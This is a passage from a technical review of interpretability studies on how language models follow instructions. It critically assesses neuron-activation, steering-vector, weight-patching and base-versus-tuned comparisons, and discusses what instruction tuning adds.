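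The common hierarchy is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. The team classified components as upstream or downstream by whether they came before or after the layer chosen for v, so every constraint would have both. A similar sequence of early neurons, middle heads and late neurons might appear for any behaviour that training adds. Applying the same analysis to a model tuned only for mathematics would show whether the hierarchy is specific to instructions.

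The team analyzed only some of the constraints in IFEval and excluded the rest because their steering vectors were too weak. The results therefore describe constraints with a clear linear signal, and the model might use its weights differently for the others.

The team also used the scores to merge specialised models, giving each model more influence over the components that mattered most to its skill. Merging a code model with an instruction model this way gave an IFEval score of 54.0, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of their weights, which suggests that the scores identify something useful. But the plain average also beat the instruction model's own score of 35.5, so merging can improve adherence even without locating the right components.

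### Neurons and experts that respond to instructions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, searched for specialised parts by measuring which ones are active. Their framework, SPARCOM, uses 1,200 instructions in six categories: classification, code, general questions, generation, mathematics and summarisation. Half of the instructions in each category came from existing datasets and half from another language model. For an instruction with T tokens, the team computed how often each neuron was active:

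frequency = (number of tokens on which its activation is above zero) / T.

They called the neurons with the highest frequencies "instruction-specific". To compare two instructions, they used the Jaccard similarity of their sets of neurons,

J(A, B) = (neurons in both A and B) / (neurons in A or B or both),

and averaged it over pairs of instructions. They also examined a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. In this model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the router chose 4 of 60 experts per token in each layer. For experts, the team correlated how often two instructions used each one.

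Instructions from the same category shared more neurons and experts than instructions from different categories, most clearly for code, mathematics and classification. Categories also overlapped somewhat, especially classification and summarisation. The team interpreted the common neurons as handling instructions in general and the others as specialised.

The measurements don't support that interpretation on their own. A neuron that is active on almost every token of any text will belong to every set, even if it has nothing to do with instructions. Without comparing against ordinary text, such as statements with similar vocabulary, researchers can't distinguish a neuron for instructions from one for common words or punctuation. Code instructions may activate the same neurons because they all contain words like "function" and "list". The categories are also kinds of request, so the overlaps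 don't measure whether constraints such as JSON format and word count share neurons.

Zhang and colleagues describe the components as having a "critical role" in carrying out instructions, but they recorded only which neurons were active and report no ablation. The study shows a correlation between categories and activity, but can't show that a model needs these neurons. An ablation would have to compare switching off these neurons with switching off random neurons that are active equally often.

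In *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a method that finds neurons relevant to an instruction from the instruction's text alone, without labelled responses, and edits their activations. They report better adherence across varied tasks with no loss of quality, which is evidence that neurons found this way can influence adherence. To test for a shared component, researchers would need to find neurons using one type of constraint and measure how editing them affects adherence to another.

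### Checking the base model

All these searches can find a component in a tuned model that existed before tuning. For example, a head that attends to "as a JSON object" and writes a signal for JSON might do the same job in the base model, because pretraining data contain many requests for JSON followed by examples of it. Running the same test on both models distinguishes a new component from an old one that tuning made stronger or easier to trigger.

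SPARCOM compares the neurons selected for the same instruction before and after tuning, and reports Jaccard similarities from 0.38 to 0.62, depending on the model and category. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant change, but two sets of 1,000 neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 share 750 neurons (750 / 1,250 = 0.6). Even at 0.38, about 55% are the same. Expert use changed less, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.94. Most of this activity therefore predates tuning, at least in LLaMA-2 and the mixture-of-experts model.

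For function vectors, tuning did not change the number of heads that instructions and examples had in common, but instruction vectors usually worked better in tuned models. Davidson and colleagues tested the published training stages of OLMo-2 7B and found that instruction vectors improved after supervised finetuning and again after preference training, while a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors from tuned models also worked in several base models, as the constraint vectors did in the earlier steering experiments, so tuning seems to improve how a model forms the vector more than its ability to use one.

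Weight patching compares the base and tuned models by copying weights between them. If tuning leaves a component's weights unchanged, copying them does nothing and the recovery score is exactly zero. The method would therefore miss an unchanged head from pretraining, even if every constraint depended on it. A component with a high score may also have existed in a weaker form before tuning. To find parts that predate tuning, researchers also need to test the effect of removing components from the base model, using prompts it can already follow.

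Base models aren't a perfectly clean baseline either, because their components may come from training close to instruction tuning, even without a separate tuning stage. Instruction vectors worked well in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which learned partly from the outputs of larger models through distillation. Pretraining data can also include conversations and exercises that resemble instruction tuning.

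### What tuning has to add

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, an earlier paper by Wu and colleagues (2024), compared models before and after instruction tuning and found changes in many places. Instruction words had more influence on the tuned models' responses, and attention heads linked more words to instruction verbs such as "write". The MLP blocks also shifted towards the tasks users ask for. Davidson and colleagues cite this work for the idea that tuning mainly changes how models process instruction words.

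The attention results in *Weight Patching* fit this account, since the same heads attended more to the instruction after tuning. Both findings suggest that tuning adjusts existing heads, which doesn't require a new component dedicated to instructions. They don't rule out such a component, because tuning could make many small changes and also concentrate an important function in a few neurons. Greater influence of instruction words is also compatible with either one shared mechanism for reading instructions or many specialised ones.

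An October 2025 study, *Alignment is Localized*, compared the base version of Llama 3.2 1B with a version tuned on human preferences to see whether the change was concentrated in particular layers. It copied activations between the two models one layer at a time and measured how this affected whether the model favoured the responses that people preferred. Copying activations in the middle layers had the largest effect, while copying them in the early and late layers had little.

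That result narrows down where the effect of tuning becomes visible, but it doesn't identify a dedicated component, because a whole layer's activations can carry many separate signals at once. The middle layers may also collect a signal that other layers create, as they did for capitals in the weight patching results. A preferred response may be more polite or more detailed without meeting any particular constraint. The study tested only one pair of small models, so it gives little reason to expect the same layers to matter in others.

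Other experiments test how little training a model needs to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained base models on responses alone. This training couldn't teach the models which response belongs to which instruction, but they followed instructions afterwards. The team concluded that the models had already learned to connect instructions with responses during pretraining, and that learning what a response looks like was enough to make them follow instructions.

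They then trained models on instructions and responses from a single narrow task, such as writing poems. The models could still produce a recipe when asked for one. This result is easier to explain if circuits for different kinds of request already existed and training made the models more likely to use them. If tuning had to build a separate circuit for each kind, training on poems should not have helped with recipes.

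Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three rules by hand to adjust a base model's token probabilities. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, the base model followed instructions. The rules contain no representation of an instruction, so whatever connects the prompt to the response must have been in the base model.

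This is strong evidence that broad instruction following doesn't require tuning to create a dedicated component. It is weaker evidence about a component from pretraining, which could still be universal or specialised. Ordinary instruction tuning may also build something that these minimal methods don't, especially for exact constraints. A base model that starts to answer requests for recipes may still be unable to write one in exactly 50 words. Comparing response-only training with ordinary tuning on each IFEval constraint type would show which constraints benefit from seeing the instruction during training. Weight patching could then locate the changes that cause the difference.
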